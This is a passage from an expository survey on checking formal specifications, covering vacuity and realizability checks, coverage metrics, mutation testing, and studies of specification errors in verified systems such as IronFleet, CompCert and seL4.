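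Authors need both valid and invalid examples, because valid ones catch specifications that demand too much and invalid ones catch specifications that demand too little. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) warns that a specification can score perfectly on valid examples by accepting everything, or on invalid examples by rejecting everything.

In TLA+, a language for describing systems as state machines, users commonly get example runs by asserting something they expect to be false. A standard teaching example is the puzzle of measuring out 4 gallons with a 3-gallon jug and a 5-gallon jug. The user asserts that the large jug never holds exactly 4 gallons, and the checker finds a counterexample, which is a sequence of pourings that solves the puzzle. For a database protocol, the user might assert that no transaction ever commits. If the checker finds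 no counterexample, the specification may rule out all useful behaviour. If it prints a run in which a transaction commits before every server has agreed, a constraint is probably missing. But a surprising run can also come from an unrealistic model of the environment, or be good behaviour that the author had not considered, as with the ignored switch presses in the flight guidance project.

Examples can also help people choose between formulas. *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (2025) starts from several possible repairs to a faulty policy about who may hold keys to a secure laboratory. A tool generates cases that some repairs allow and others forbid, and the user marks each case as valid or invalid. A user who wants employees to own some keys will reject a case that leaves them with none, and the remaining repair forbids employees only the keys that open the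 laboratory. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) uses the same idea to help people who cannot write temporal logic. A user might accept a run in which a robot picks up a parcel and delivers it one step later, and reject a run in which both happen at the same step. Each answer removes every candidate formula inconsistent with it, and the method can start from millions of candidates.

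These methods depend on people being able to read the examples. Prasad and colleagues examined 58 student projects and found that 47 had custom diagrams, usually because the default ones were too cluttered. One student called the default graphs "essentially useless for more than 10 or so atoms", where an atom is a single object in the example. In *Understanding Queries by Conditional Instances* (2022), undergraduates looked for two errors in a database query. Of those who saw one ordinary example, 31 per cent found no error and nobody found both. Of those who saw two examples of a more general kind, which use conditions in place of some fixed values, nearly everyone found at least one error and 64 per cent found both. Database queries are not temporal specifications, but the result suggests that one example run is too few.

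### Statements that should follow, and statements that should not

Engineers can also test a specification by trying to prove simple statements, called sanity properties, from it. Some of these should follow from the specification. For example, D2, the second attempt at a shutdown condition, should imply that an agent that has halted never works again. To test this, engineers have to check whether every system that meets D2 behaves that way. The agent that halts for one step and then resumes meets D2 but does not. Engineers who checked only the agent they intended would miss this gap, because that agent does stay halted.

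Other sanity properties should not be provable. The extreme case is "false", which follows only if the requirements contradict each other. A milder case for the university is "nobody who is both a professor and a student is enrolled", which follows from the students' most common wrong formula but should not follow from a correct one. A failed proof attempt is only weak evidence that such a statement does not follow, because the prover may have missed a proof. An example that meets the specification and makes the statement false is much stronger evidence, and it gives the author another run to read.

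Cunha and Macedo recommend checking even consequences that look trivial, since authors find it hard to think of test cases that catch subtle errors. Researchers have also proved statements about the specification of IronFleet, a verified distributed system, to find out what the specification guarantees. Choosing which statements to check is difficult. D2's authors would have had to think of permanence to test for it, and then they might have put it in the definition.

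### Requirements that no system can meet

Some sanity checks do not depend on the author's imagination, because they apply to any specification. The most basic is satisfiability, which asks whether at least one system meets the requirement. For a set of requirements, the corresponding property is consistency: one system must be able to meet them all. Suppose a shared printer has these two requirements:

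- issue a grant at every step;
- never issue grants at two steps in a row.

Each is satisfiable, but the two together are not.

An engineer might repair the pair by weakening the first to "issue a grant at the step after every request". The requirements are now consistent, since a run with a single request and a single grant meets both. But users control the requests, and if they send requests at two steps in a row, the printer controller must issue two grants in a row to meet the first requirement, which violates the second. The requirements are therefore not realizable, meaning that no system can meet them whatever the environment does, without knowing the future. Some runs meet the requirement "issue a grant exactly when a request will arrive at the next step", but it isn't realizable either, because a controller would have to predict the requests.

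The printer's requirements become realizable if the engineer assumes that requests never arrive at two steps in a row. A controller that issues a grant only after a request then meets both requirements. But the proof now depends on this assumption about the environment, so it does not apply to the deployed printer if real users send consecutive requests.

*Plenty to FRET About* (2026) reports a realizability check on requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. FRET, a tool developed at NASA, translates requirements from restricted English into temporal logic and analyses each group of connected requirements separately to keep the task manageable. The check found conflicting requirements, and the researchers ran it again after changing them, because a change to one requirement can create a conflict with another. The check treats a requirement that should hold with a stated probability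 as one that must always hold, so a conflict it finds may disappear once the probabilities are taken into account.

### Requirements that switch each other off

Requirements can be consistent and still make each other pointless. Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011), in *Vacuous Real-time Requirements*, give this pair:

- if the button is held for more than 5 seconds, the assist function never stays off for more than 10 seconds;
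- the button is never held for more than 3 seconds.

A system can meet both requirements, but only if the condition that triggers the first never occurs. Post and colleagues call a requirement vacuous in a set if, given the others, it is equivalent to a simpler version of itself. Here the first requirement is equivalent to "the button is never held for more than 5 seconds".

Their test needs only the requirements, not a design. It describes each requirement as a forbidden sequence of phases. For the first requirement above, the sequence is a long press with the function off, followed by a long period with the function still off. A small automaton tracks how far a run has got through the sequence. The program combines the automata for all the requirements and checks, for each requirement, whether any run can reach the last stage before a violation. If none can, the final part of that requirement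 never excludes anything, so the requirement is vacuous.

Post and colleagues applied the vacuity check to ten software components from automotive projects at Bosch. The components had more than 200 requirements in total, all of which had already gone through informal review. Eight components had no vacuous requirements. The check could not finish on another, which had only ten requirements but a combined automaton with about 340,000 transitions. The last component had 81 requirements, and the check found one to be vacuous. That requirement described what should happen when the accelerator pedal is at 0 and the driver is braking. Another requirement, more than 60 places earlier, gave the pedal's range as "between 0 and 100", and its formal version excluded the endpoints, so the pedal could never be at 0. Finding and correcting the error took about half an hour.

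One error in ten components is a low yield, although reviewers had already had a chance to remove the easy ones. Errors like this are hard to catch in review because each of the two sentences is harmless alone, and readers tend to settle an ambiguity without noticing it. A consistency check would not have found the error either, because a car whose pedal never reaches 0 meets all 81 requirements.

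### Proofs that a specification is broken

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, turned such checks into a way for AI agents to dispute the specifications they receive. Vero, published in August 2026, is a benchmark in which agents write programs and prove them correct in Lean. It contains 43 projects adapted from real software, with 2,705 specifications. If a specification is wrong, an agent may fail through no fault of its own, so the benchmark also accepts three kinds of machine-checked evidence against its own contents:

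- a proof that the reference program fails at least one of the specifications;
- a proof that no program can meet a particular specification;
- a proof that no program can meet a group of specifications together, along with a proof that each can be met separately.

Lean can express the last two because each Vero specification is a condition on an arbitrary implementation. "No implementation satisfies this specification" is therefore an ordinary mathematical statement that an agent can try to prove.

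While building the benchmark, Ye and colleagues confirmed 38 defective specifications in 9 of the projects this way, along with 6 groups of conflicting specifications. They repaired all of them before release. One conflict concerned Base64, a way of writing binary data as text that uses "=" only as padding, to fill space at the end. One specification required a function to recognise "=" as padding, while another required it to reject all the characters between "9" and "A" in the character table, which include "=". Manual review had missed the contradiction, although the proof takes one line.

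Missing conditions accounted for 17 of the 38 defects. Three specifications for a key-value store were meant to hold for any way of comparing keys, and an agent refuted them with nonsensical comparisons, such as one that gives the same answer for every pair. In another project, a specification stated that combining two strings of bits preserves the length of the first, which is false if the second is shorter. A related group of specifications about counting bits was still false for extremely long strings after the first repair, and a second agent caught the mistake. Ye and colleagues then proved that the repaired specifications held for the reference program, since ruling out the old counterexample would not have shown that they were true.

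The 38 defects are about 1.4 per cent of the specifications, but this is not an estimate of how many were wrong, because sixteen of the defects came from a single project and the audit can find only specifications that are false or impossible to meet. It misses specifications that are too weak, because they are easy to satisfy and the audit has nothing to refute. Ye and colleagues accept that the audit cannot show that a specification is correct or complete, and rely on manual review for that.

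Automated provers may come to produce evidence of this kind as a routine by-product. *MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI prover that returns a machine-checked refutation when the theorem it was asked to prove turns out to be false.

### How well people read formulas

Manual review assumes that reviewers understand the formulas. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues tested this assumption for linear temporal logic in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022). They asked participants to translate English sentences into formulas and formulas into English. The participants were students in a university applied logic course and researchers, mostly in formal methods, who had all used the logic before.

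| Group | Wrong answers when writing formulas | Wrong answers when reading formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |

These figures probably overstate the error rate in everyday work, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had produced many mistakes in an earlier round, and participants had no tool to check what their formulas meant. But the formulas were also far shorter than most industrial specifications.

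The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". Someone who wants "once x happens, y holds forever" might write G(x → y), which requires y only at the moments when x holds. The most common trouble in reading formulas was with "until". The formula p U q requires q to happen eventually, but about half of the first group of students and 9 of the 11 in the second thought it allowed q never to happen. Someone with this misconception could write "locked U code" to keep a door locked until somebody types the code. The formula also requires somebody to type the code, which no lock can guarantee.

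Another question used a formula about a red light, G(red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red)). Several people answered that the light blinks forever, overlooking that the formula also holds if the light never comes on. Greenman and colleagues suspect that people would have avoided this mistake if the question had also asked for one run that satisfies the formula and one that does not.

Checking whether a specification is good enough for a purpose seems to be harder still. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. For each one, participants had to decide whether every plan that met it would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could meet it. They were right 45 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. They tended to approve specifications whether or not they were valid, and did worst on those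 that allowed the team to lose. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference to accuracy. The 13 people who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped once they found one winning plan. If so, a witness could encourage the same mistake, since it shows one good run but not whether the others are good. They also propose showing example runs next to the specification and asking people to choose between several specifications instead of approving one, but they tested neither idea.

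### Recognising a wrong example

A person has to notice that an example is wrong, however a tool produces it. Under Prasad and colleagues' definition, only human judgement can identify a bad instance. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a set of 300 test problems contained 14 specification errors, and one of the researchers found 9 of them only by comparing each Lean file with its plain-language description. In those 9 cases, the specification had already been proved to agree with a program for testing outputs, but the program had been written to match the same wrong condition.

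Reading an example does not help if the reader shares the mistake. A student who believes that professors cannot be students will reject an example in which a professor is enrolled as a student, rather than reject the formula. Engineers who have misread a standard will likewise approve a run that follows their misreading.

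## How can one tell whether a specification says enough?

A model checker visits every state that a system can reach, but a passing check can leave some of the system's behavior untested. Hoskote's Intel patent, *Property coverage in formal verification*, gives the example of a counter with one input that stalls it and another that resets it. The property requires the count to rise by one at the next step if both inputs are off and the count is below 5. The checker tests the count only in states that directly follow one meeting those conditions, so the counter could do anything after a stall or a reset and still pass.

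In formal verification, coverage concerns how much of the system's behaviour the specification constrains. People who test chips and programs instead measure the share of the code or circuit that their tests exercise, but every model-checking run would score 100 per cent on that measure.

### Changing one value at a time

*Coverage estimation for symbolic model checking* (Hoskote, Kam and colleagues, 1999) proposed a measure of this kind. The engineer chooses one output of the system, called the observed signal. A state is covered if reversing the signal's value in that state, and changing nothing else, makes the specification fail. Coverage is the fraction of reachable states that are covered.

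The following machine, made up for illustration, grants each request one step after it arrives. The environment controls the request signal, and the machine controls the grant signal. There are four states:

- *idle*: no request and no grant;
- *asked*: a request and no grant;
- *served*: a grant and no request;
- *overlap*: a grant for the last request while a new request arrives.

If there is a request now (asked or overlap), the next state is served or overlap. If there is no request (idle or served), the next state is idle or asked. The machine starts in idle or asked.

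The engineers begin with the property

P1: AG(request → AX grant).

The machine meets P1. To measure coverage, we reverse the grant signal in each state in turn. If the grant disappears from served or overlap, some request goes unanswered and P1 fails, so P1 covers both states. If a grant appears in idle or asked, P1 still holds, because it requires grants after requests and forbids none. Coverage is therefore 50 per cent. The uncovered states also point to what is missing, which is a rule against grants that nobody requested:

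P2: AG(not request → AX not grant).

| State with grant reversed | P1 alone | P1 and P2 |
|---|---|---|
| idle | holds: uncovered | fails: covered |
| asked | holds: uncovered | fails: covered |
| served | fails: covered | fails: covered |
| overlap | fails: covered | fails: covered |
| Coverage | 50% | 100% |

Reversing the request signal would make no sense, because the environment sets it and can set it either way. In *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*, Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi argue that every coverage measure should separate the system from its environment in this way and apply only to what the system controls.

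Coverage can be computed by running the model checker once for each state, but the work then grows with the square of the number of states. Because the modified systems are nearly identical, Chockler and colleagues give an algorithm that shares work between them. Its average running time grows only slightly faster than the number of states. The Intel algorithm takes about as much computation as model checking, but it accepts only a restricted set of formulas and does not exactly follow the definition above. Chockler and colleagues object that it can give different coverage to two formulas with the same meaning, and can report covered states even for a formula that is true of every system.

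### Gaps in the verification of real chips

Hoskote measured coverage on three circuits from a microprocessor design, using properties the circuits had already passed. One circuit was a buffer that stores incoming entries by priority. Its properties were meant to handle every case, but the uncovered states showed that none applied when low-priority entries arrived at an empty buffer. The engineers added a property for that case and it failed, which revealed a bug in the buffer.

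Another circuit was a circular queue with a bit that toggles whenever the reading or writing position wraps around to the start. Coverage for that bit was 60 per cent, and three more properties did not raise it to 100. The engineers then examined runs leading to the uncovered states. They found that no property specified the bit's value when the writing position wrapped around while the queue was stalled, and adding one that did raised coverage to 100 per cent. These models were small, with at most 38 variables, and three circuits are too few to show how common such gaps are.

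In *Coverage Models for Formal Verification*, Feng, Chen and Muchandikar describe a larger design with 5,423 assertions, whose verification had been declared a success. They used a cruder test, which checks only whether the wiring allows each register (a small unit of storage) to influence any signal mentioned in an assertion. Of the 7,607 registers, 1,375 (18 per cent) could not, so no assertion could have detected a fault in them.

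Feng and colleagues also measure which parts of a design remain reachable under the engineers' assumptions about its inputs. In one case, a line in a setup file disabled a counter, so it could never increase during verification. Manual review could easily have missed the line because it was in neither the design nor the list of properties.

### Comparing a system with everything its specification allows

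P1 and P2 together cover every state of the request-and-grant machine, but they restrict only what happens one step after some state, so a machine that starts by issuing a grant nobody requested could meet both. Reversing the grant signal in idle does not expose this gap, because the machine can return to idle later, and P2 fails then. Reversing signals also leaves the transitions between states unchanged, so it cannot produce the agent that halts for one step and then resumes. D2 admits that agent, which differs from the intended one only in a transition.

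Sagi Katz, working with Orna Grumberg and Danny Geist, developed a method that can find such gaps. As Katz, in *Techniques for increasing Coverage of Formal Verification*, explains, a program first builds the most general system that the specification allows, known as a tableau, which includes every behaviour that meets the formula. The program then matches the tableau with the real system step by step and lists four kinds of difference:

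- start states in the tableau that the real system lacks;
- other states in the tableau that the real system lacks;
- transitions in the tableau that the real system lacks;
- states in the tableau that correspond to several states of the real system.

The tableau for P1 alone has a transition from idle to served, a grant without a request, which the real machine does not have. Adding P2 removes that transition, but the tableau can still start in served or overlap. A third property, P3, rules out a grant at the start. Adding it removes those two start states, and the tableau then matches the machine. Katz's own example is an arbiter, a circuit that shares a resource between two users, and its specification begins with a clause like P3.

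Katz proves that if the tableau has no unmatched start states, states or transitions, the tableau and the design can each match every step of the other. The specification then fully describes the design's observable behaviour, and engineers can stop adding properties. The fourth kind of difference can reveal redundancy in the design, such as two states that serve the same purpose.

An unmatched state or transition can mean that the specification is too loose, that the designers forgot to build something, or that the model of the environment is faulty, and a person has to decide which. For example, if the environment model never produced a request directly after a grant, the missing transition would appear on the list. Katz points out that a restricted environment can hide a bug even when the specification is complete.

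Chockler and colleagues consider this approach too strict, because a system passes only if the specification describes its behaviour step by step, but they want specifications to be much more abstract than the systems that implement them. For example, an engineer may deliberately allow a grant after either one step or two, and the comparison would report whichever option the system never uses. Chockler and colleagues also note that the computation can grow exponentially with the length of the specification.

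Katz reduces both problems by building a smaller tableau that leaves open anything the formula does not mention. For the arbiter, this tableau has 20 states, whereas an older construction would have 32,768. The user can ignore differences in signals that the specification leaves open. But if the specification explicitly offers two options and the system uses only one, the method still reports a difference. The method is most useful when engineers want to describe a small component fully, and less useful when they want to state a few essential requirements.

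### Why coverage and vacuity are related

Kupferman argues that coverage and vacuity checks are in many respects the same. Both repeat a successful verification after a deliberate change, to the specification in a vacuity check and to the system in a coverage check. A second success is a warning. For P1, replacing "grant" with "false" in the formula makes the check fail, as does removing the grant from the machine's served state, which shows that both parts matter.

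Katz, by contrast, calls vacuity "orthogonal" to coverage, meaning that neither result determines the other. The request-and-grant example supports this view too. Every part of P1 affects the result, yet P1 covers only half the states. If the engineers added a redundant clause to P1, P2 and P3, coverage would remain at 100 per cent even though the clause had no effect on the result. Engineers therefore need both checks, because they find different faults even though they share a procedure.

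Because coverage and vacuity checks share a procedure, researchers can use a vacuity check to fix a flaw in a coverage check. A natural way to test whether a specification refers to some behaviour is to delete that behaviour from the system and see whether the specification fails. But a formula that holds on every path still holds when some paths are removed, so the deletion can never make it fail. In *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification*, Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi propose checking whether the formula becomes vacuous instead. Their example requires every grant to one user to be followed eventually by a grant to another. After the state with the first user's grant is deleted, the formula is true only because that user never receives a grant, which shows that the deleted state played a part in the original result.

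### Which parts of a program a proof used

Engineers who verify software can measure coverage without changing the program, by recording which parts of it the proof needed. In *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*, Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016) developed a method for model checking that extracts a set of parts sufficient for the proof. They say this set explains why a check passed, just as a counterexample explains why one failed.

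Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, apply the idea at Amazon to Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications alongside their code. The tool works in three steps:

1. It translates the program and its specification into logical statements, gives each a label, and adds the claim that some required property fails.
2. An automated solver shows that these statements contradict one another, so the property cannot fail.
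3. The solver returns the labels of the statements it used to reach the contradiction. The proof did not need anything else.

Tomb and Joshi give the example of a binary search, which looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. The programmer requires the list to be sorted but does not specify what the function should return. Dafny still proves automatically that the program never reads outside the list. The proof uses the line that computes the middle position, but not the requirement that the list be sorted or either of the lines that return an answer, so the function could return any number and still pass.

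What an unused part means depends on its role:

- If the proof does not use an assignment or a function call, the specification does not constrain it or the program never reaches it.
- If the proof does not use an assumption, the assumption is unnecessary.
- If the proof of a required property does not use the property itself, the tool proved it from a contradiction, so it holds vacuously.

Tomb and Joshi ran the tool on four Dafny code bases with almost 23,000 proof goals. It produced about 700 warnings, roughly three quarters of them about redundant assumptions or assertions. Another 69 came from a contradiction in the background axioms that Dafny adds to proofs, and its developers have since repaired that contradiction. Total running time rose by 20 to 73 per cent, mostly because of a few difficult proofs, while the median proof took at most 6 per cent longer. Dafny highlights unconstrained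 code on the screen instead of issuing warnings about it, so the warning count does not measure how often the specifications required too little. *ProofPulse*, an interactive coverage tool from 2026, also analyses Dafny proofs.

A part of the program can count as used even if the specification barely constrains it. Suppose the specification only required binary search to return a number smaller than the length of the list. The proof would use both return lines, because changing either to return a huge number would break the requirement. But a function that always returned −1, the value for "not found", would still meet the specification. The solver may also list statements that the proof did not need, which hides some gaps.

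### Changing programs and judging what survives

Mutation testing can catch the function that always returns −1. A program makes small changes to the code, such as replacing "less than" with "at most", deleting a line or returning a different value, and runs the verifier on each altered copy, called a mutant. A mutant survives if it still passes. Certora's *Checking Specifications* directs users to mutation testing because a vacuity check is not a good measure of coverage.

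*MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) describes a tool that makes 40 kinds of change to Dafny programs and applies it to 794 of them. Inspecting some of the surviving mutants revealed five weak specifications, an average of one per 241 lines of code, but the total is unknown because the other survivors were not inspected.

People have to inspect survivors because many are harmless. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports on programs that check the answers of untrusted solvers. Of 492 mutants that compiled, 96 passed verification, and an AI agent sorted them by cause:

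| Why the mutant survived | Mutants |
|---|---|
| It rejects more answers than the original, which the specification allows | 32 |
| It changes code whose output a later step checks | 25 |
| It changes an example function whose specification is missing or too weak | 19 |
| It behaves the same as the original | 10 |
| It changes the output stage, which the researchers had trusted without proof | 5 |
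| It changes initial values that the specification leaves open | 5 |

Because of the mutants in the output stage, the researchers verified that stage too. At least 35 of the others were harmless, because they behaved the same as the original or a later step checked their output. Whether the 32 that reject more answers matter depends on what users want. The specification requires only that the checker never accept a wrong answer, so a checker that rejected everything would meet it. This may be acceptable if the checker's only purpose is to prevent errors, but it would be a serious gap if people relied on it to approve correct answers.

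Chip engineers make similar judgements. Hoskote lets users exclude states in which the observed signal's value is irrelevant. Feng and colleagues let reviewers waive uncovered parts that other tests will check. They report 100 per cent coverage on one project after such waivers and after excluding code that could never run, so the figure means that engineers had dealt with every gap, sometimes by accepting it. A definition of coverage can also make a useful state look irrelevant. If a specification requires every request to be granted eventually and the machine grants each one twice, the specification still holds when either grant is removed, so neither state counts as covered.

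A mutation score can compare specifications, but it does not show how to repair them. *Spec-Harness* (2026) takes a short function that switches a letter between upper and lower case, and tests three specifications against 33 mutants, which are altered versions of the code. An exact specification detects 94 per cent of them and a flawed AI-written one detects 36 per cent. An empty specification, which requires nothing, still scores 9 per cent because the verifier could not complete a proof about some of the mutants. The flawed specification requires too little of the output and too much of the input, so its author has to strengthen the output conditions and weaken the input conditions, but the single score does not separate the two faults.

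The scoring method comes from *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025), which compared it with human judgement on 20 AI-written specifications. Annotators considered 8 complete and 12 incomplete. The paper concludes that mutation is a reliable measure of completeness, though 20 specifications is a small sample to support that.

Scores can be much higher when a project selects for them. The specifications in *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models repair real software and prove the repairs correct, reject 25,163 of 25,457 mutants, about 99 per cent. They also reject all 1,709 pre-repair versions of the code in one part of the benchmark. But the benchmark includes a specification only if it rejects at least 80 per cent of its mutants, so these results do not show how strong specifications usually are. *SWE-Proof* treats the score as a bound on how loose a specification is,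 and does not claim that it measures correctness.

### Requirements missing from both the system and the specification

All these methods compare a specification with a system that already exists, so they cannot reveal a requirement that both omit. For example, users of the request-and-grant machine may need to cancel a request, after which the machine should withhold the grant. The methods would miss this requirement if neither the specification nor the machine provided for cancellation.

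1. The designers forget about cancellation. They build a machine without a cancel signal and write P1, P2 and P3.
2. The model checker confirms that the machine meets all three properties.
3. The coverage tool reverses the grant signal in each state. At least one property fails every time, so coverage is 100 per cent.
4. Katz's method builds the most general system that the properties allow. It has no cancel signal either, and it matches the machine exactly.

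All of these results are correct, but users still cannot cancel a request. Mutation could even make the specification look better than it is. If a mutation made the machine handle cancellation properly, the machine would sometimes withhold a grant after a request, and P1 would fail. A mutation tool would count that failure in the specification's favour, although the mutant is the machine users wanted.

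Such omissions are more likely when the same person designs the system and writes the specification. Chockler and colleagues point out that this is often the case, so a behaviour missing from the specification has probably escaped the designer's attention too. In the priority buffer, by contrast, the machine could reach the state that the specification left out, so the coverage tool could find it.

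A mistake that the specification shares with the system, such as a misread standard, likewise goes undetected. *SpecRL* (2026) describes a method that trains AI models to write stronger specifications by rewarding the models when their specifications reject wrong outputs. It treats an output as wrong if the existing program would not produce it. If that program has a bug, the method can reward a specification for rejecting the right answer.

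Comparing the specification with another specification avoids this dependence on the system. *Design Intent Coverage Revisited* considers designs that have both global properties and properties for each component. It requires every run that violates a global property to violate at least one component property too. If the component engineers forget cancellation, this comparison can detect the omission, as long as the global properties include it.

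## How often do verified systems turn out to have wrong specifications?

Checks for vacuity and coverage find particular errors in a specification, but they don't show how many errors remain in finished work. To find that out, someone has to search a system with a completed proof for errors its makers missed, and few people have done this. When Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues published *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* in 2017, they knew of only one earlier study of a verified implementation, a project that tested C compilers.

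### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several servers that should act like one reliable server, even if messages go missing or a server crashes. Fonseca and colleagues chose three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi keep copies of a service on several servers, which agree on one order for all operations. Chapar stores data under a weaker guarantee, called causal consistency, that a client who can see the effect of an event can also see the event.

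The researchers read the code and specifications, and ran the servers with simulated network and disk faults. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also looked for bugs known from unverified systems. In more than eight months, they found 16 bugs: 2 in specifications, 3 in verification tools and 11 in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk.

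One of the tool bugs made every IronFleet proof worthless on some machines, because any program passed verification, even one that asserted "false". IronFleet came with incompatible libraries that made the prover crash. The program that ran the verifier missed the message reporting the crash because it stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message.

Many of the shim bugs came from wrong assumptions about the system's environment. Chapar's proof assumes a reliable network, for example, but its servers sent each other updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one, and a client could then read a reply but not the request that prompted it. Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang.

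None of the 16 bugs was in the proved protocols, although the researchers looked specifically for protocol bugs. They also sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals. The unverified systems are large products with many users and features, and the researchers counted their reported bugs instead of searching for new ones. Even so, the proofs seem to have removed a kind of error that still occurs in mature systems.

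### Two specifications that allowed wrong behaviour

IronFleet is meant to provide linearizability, which means that each operation appears to happen at a single instant between the request and the reply. Suppose a client asks the service to add 1 to a counter, the reply gets lost, and the client sends the request again. If the servers treat the repeated request as new, the counter rises by 2. IronFleet's servers avoid this by recognising repeated requests, but the specification does not require them to. Fonseca and colleagues switched off the duplicate detection by changing seven lines of code, and the altered system still passed verification.

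IronFleet's developers confirmed the facts but disputed that this was a bug. They replied that linearizability, as they understood it, does not include executing each request exactly once, that the service running on top of IronFleet could remove duplicates itself, and that they had known about the omission. They added a comment to the source code to clarify this. Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug because applications generally expect this guarantee from such a library and would give wrong results without it, though they admit they did not notice the omission at first. A developer who relied on the proof could easily have assumed more than it guaranteed, whichever definition of linearizability is right.

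The error in Chapar is simpler. To test causal consistency, its developers wrote a small example in which one client uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". Another client reads the post and, if it finds "Uploaded", reads the photo, which should be there. The assertion was supposed to check that the photo was not empty, but it checked the post instead. The program had just established that the post was not empty, so the assertion was true on every run, even when the photo was missing. No other assertion in that client tested causal consistency.

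A standard vacuity check, which replaces parts of the assertion one at a time, would probably not expose this mistake. The assertion amounts to "if the post says 'Uploaded', then the post is not empty". Replacing the second half with "false" makes the assertion fail, because the post sometimes says "Uploaded". Replacing the first half with "true" also makes it fail, because the post is sometimes empty. An engineer would have to ask whether the assertion is true of every possible system, as with the beginner's formula "error until error".

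Neither error affected the running servers. MIT's lecture notes on the study, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, mention similar gaps in other verified systems. The theorem about NetCore, a system for programming networks, does not cover the packets NetCore sends out. For FSCQ, a verified file system, the specification of one operation for saving data to disk did not match what some users expected, and the specification did not require particular error codes.

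### Breaking the system to test its specification

Fonseca and colleagues built two tests that can reveal an omission like IronFleet's. One, negative testing, uses a mutation tool that disables random parts of the implementation by changing conditions, blocking data updates or removing statements.

The researchers ran the tool on three IronFleet functions. On average, it needed 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to switch off duplicate detection without making verification fail. Some of these numbers are high because IronFleet describes its behaviour at two levels, the protocol and the implementation, and a random change passes only if it alters both in matching ways. The figures may understate the work needed to find an unknown gap, since the researchers already knew what was missing and had chosen the functions to alter.

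The other test needs no changes to the system. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter service and proved that after a client issues a single counter operation, the counter can have any value. A counter should not behave this way, so the proof exposed the omission. They recommend that such tests be written by people who did not write the specification, since those who did may overlook the same thing twice.

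The full set of tools can detect 13 of the 16 bugs, including IronFleet's specification error but not Chapar's. The researchers built them after finding most of these bugs, so this figure does not show how well the tools would work on a new system.

### A verified compiler

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces behaves like the source program. The proof relies on two large specifications, which describe what C programs mean and what the processor's instructions do. If either description is wrong, the compiler can produce wrong code without contradicting the theorem.

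In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers using Csmith, their tool for generating random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and looked for differences in output. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

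"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports six bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code, all in the front end, which the proof did not cover at the time. In one of them, the compiler treated a signed comparison with −1 as unsigned and got the wrong answer. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to cover more of the front end.

Two further bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has a 16-bit field for a number, which can be no lower than −32,768, but CompCert put −44,432 into it. The description set no limit on this number, so the proof accepted an instruction that the real processor cannot represent. The developers had assumed that the assembler, which turns the instructions into machine code, would reject numbers that were too large. It did, so the error in the specification caused a visible failure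 instead of silently wrong results.

Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes. But in CompCert's optimiser, which the proof covered, they found none of the errors they had found in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011 they had spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors.

Later work still found errors in the description of the target language. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) mentions two pseudo-instructions, which CompCert expands into several real ones. The real instructions overwrote some registers, but the formal description omitted this. A proof based on that description could rely on a value in one of those registers after it had been overwritten.

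A flaw in the proof checker could also undermine the theorem. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, the proof assistant behind CompCert. They think it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers would accidentally trigger such a bug and miss it in both inspection and testing. An incomplete description of an instruction can undermine the theorem without such an accident, because the proof relies on the description as written.

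*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), about a control system for nuclear plants, cites tests in which CompCert's bug rate was orders of magnitude lower than that of ordinary compilers. The comparison covers bugs of every kind in compiled programs, so it does not show how often the formal specifications are wrong.

### Errors that the seL4 proof brought to light

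The team that verified seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C, found many errors in its specification before finishing the proof. They described the kernel at three levels: an abstract specification of what it does, a more detailed, executable design, and the C code. They then proved that the design follows the abstract specification and that the C code follows the design.

While proving the link between the specification and the design, the team made about 300 changes to the specification and 200 to the design. About half of these changes related to bugs, and the rest made the proof easier. Slides by NICTA (2009), the Australian research institute behind the project, list about 150 bugs in the specification, about 150 in the design and 160 in the C code. Testing before the proof had found only 16. The abstract specification had 4,900 lines, so the team found roughly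 one bug per 33 lines.

The proof could expose errors in the specification because, besides comparing two descriptions, the team had to prove more than 150 invariants. Many were about the kernel's data, such as that every reference still in use points to an object of the right type. If an operation lacked a check on the user's input, the proof of some invariant would fail. Other changes made the specification more realistic. For example, at the C stage the team added 34 restrictions that users needed to know about, such as the largest permitted identifier for an address space.

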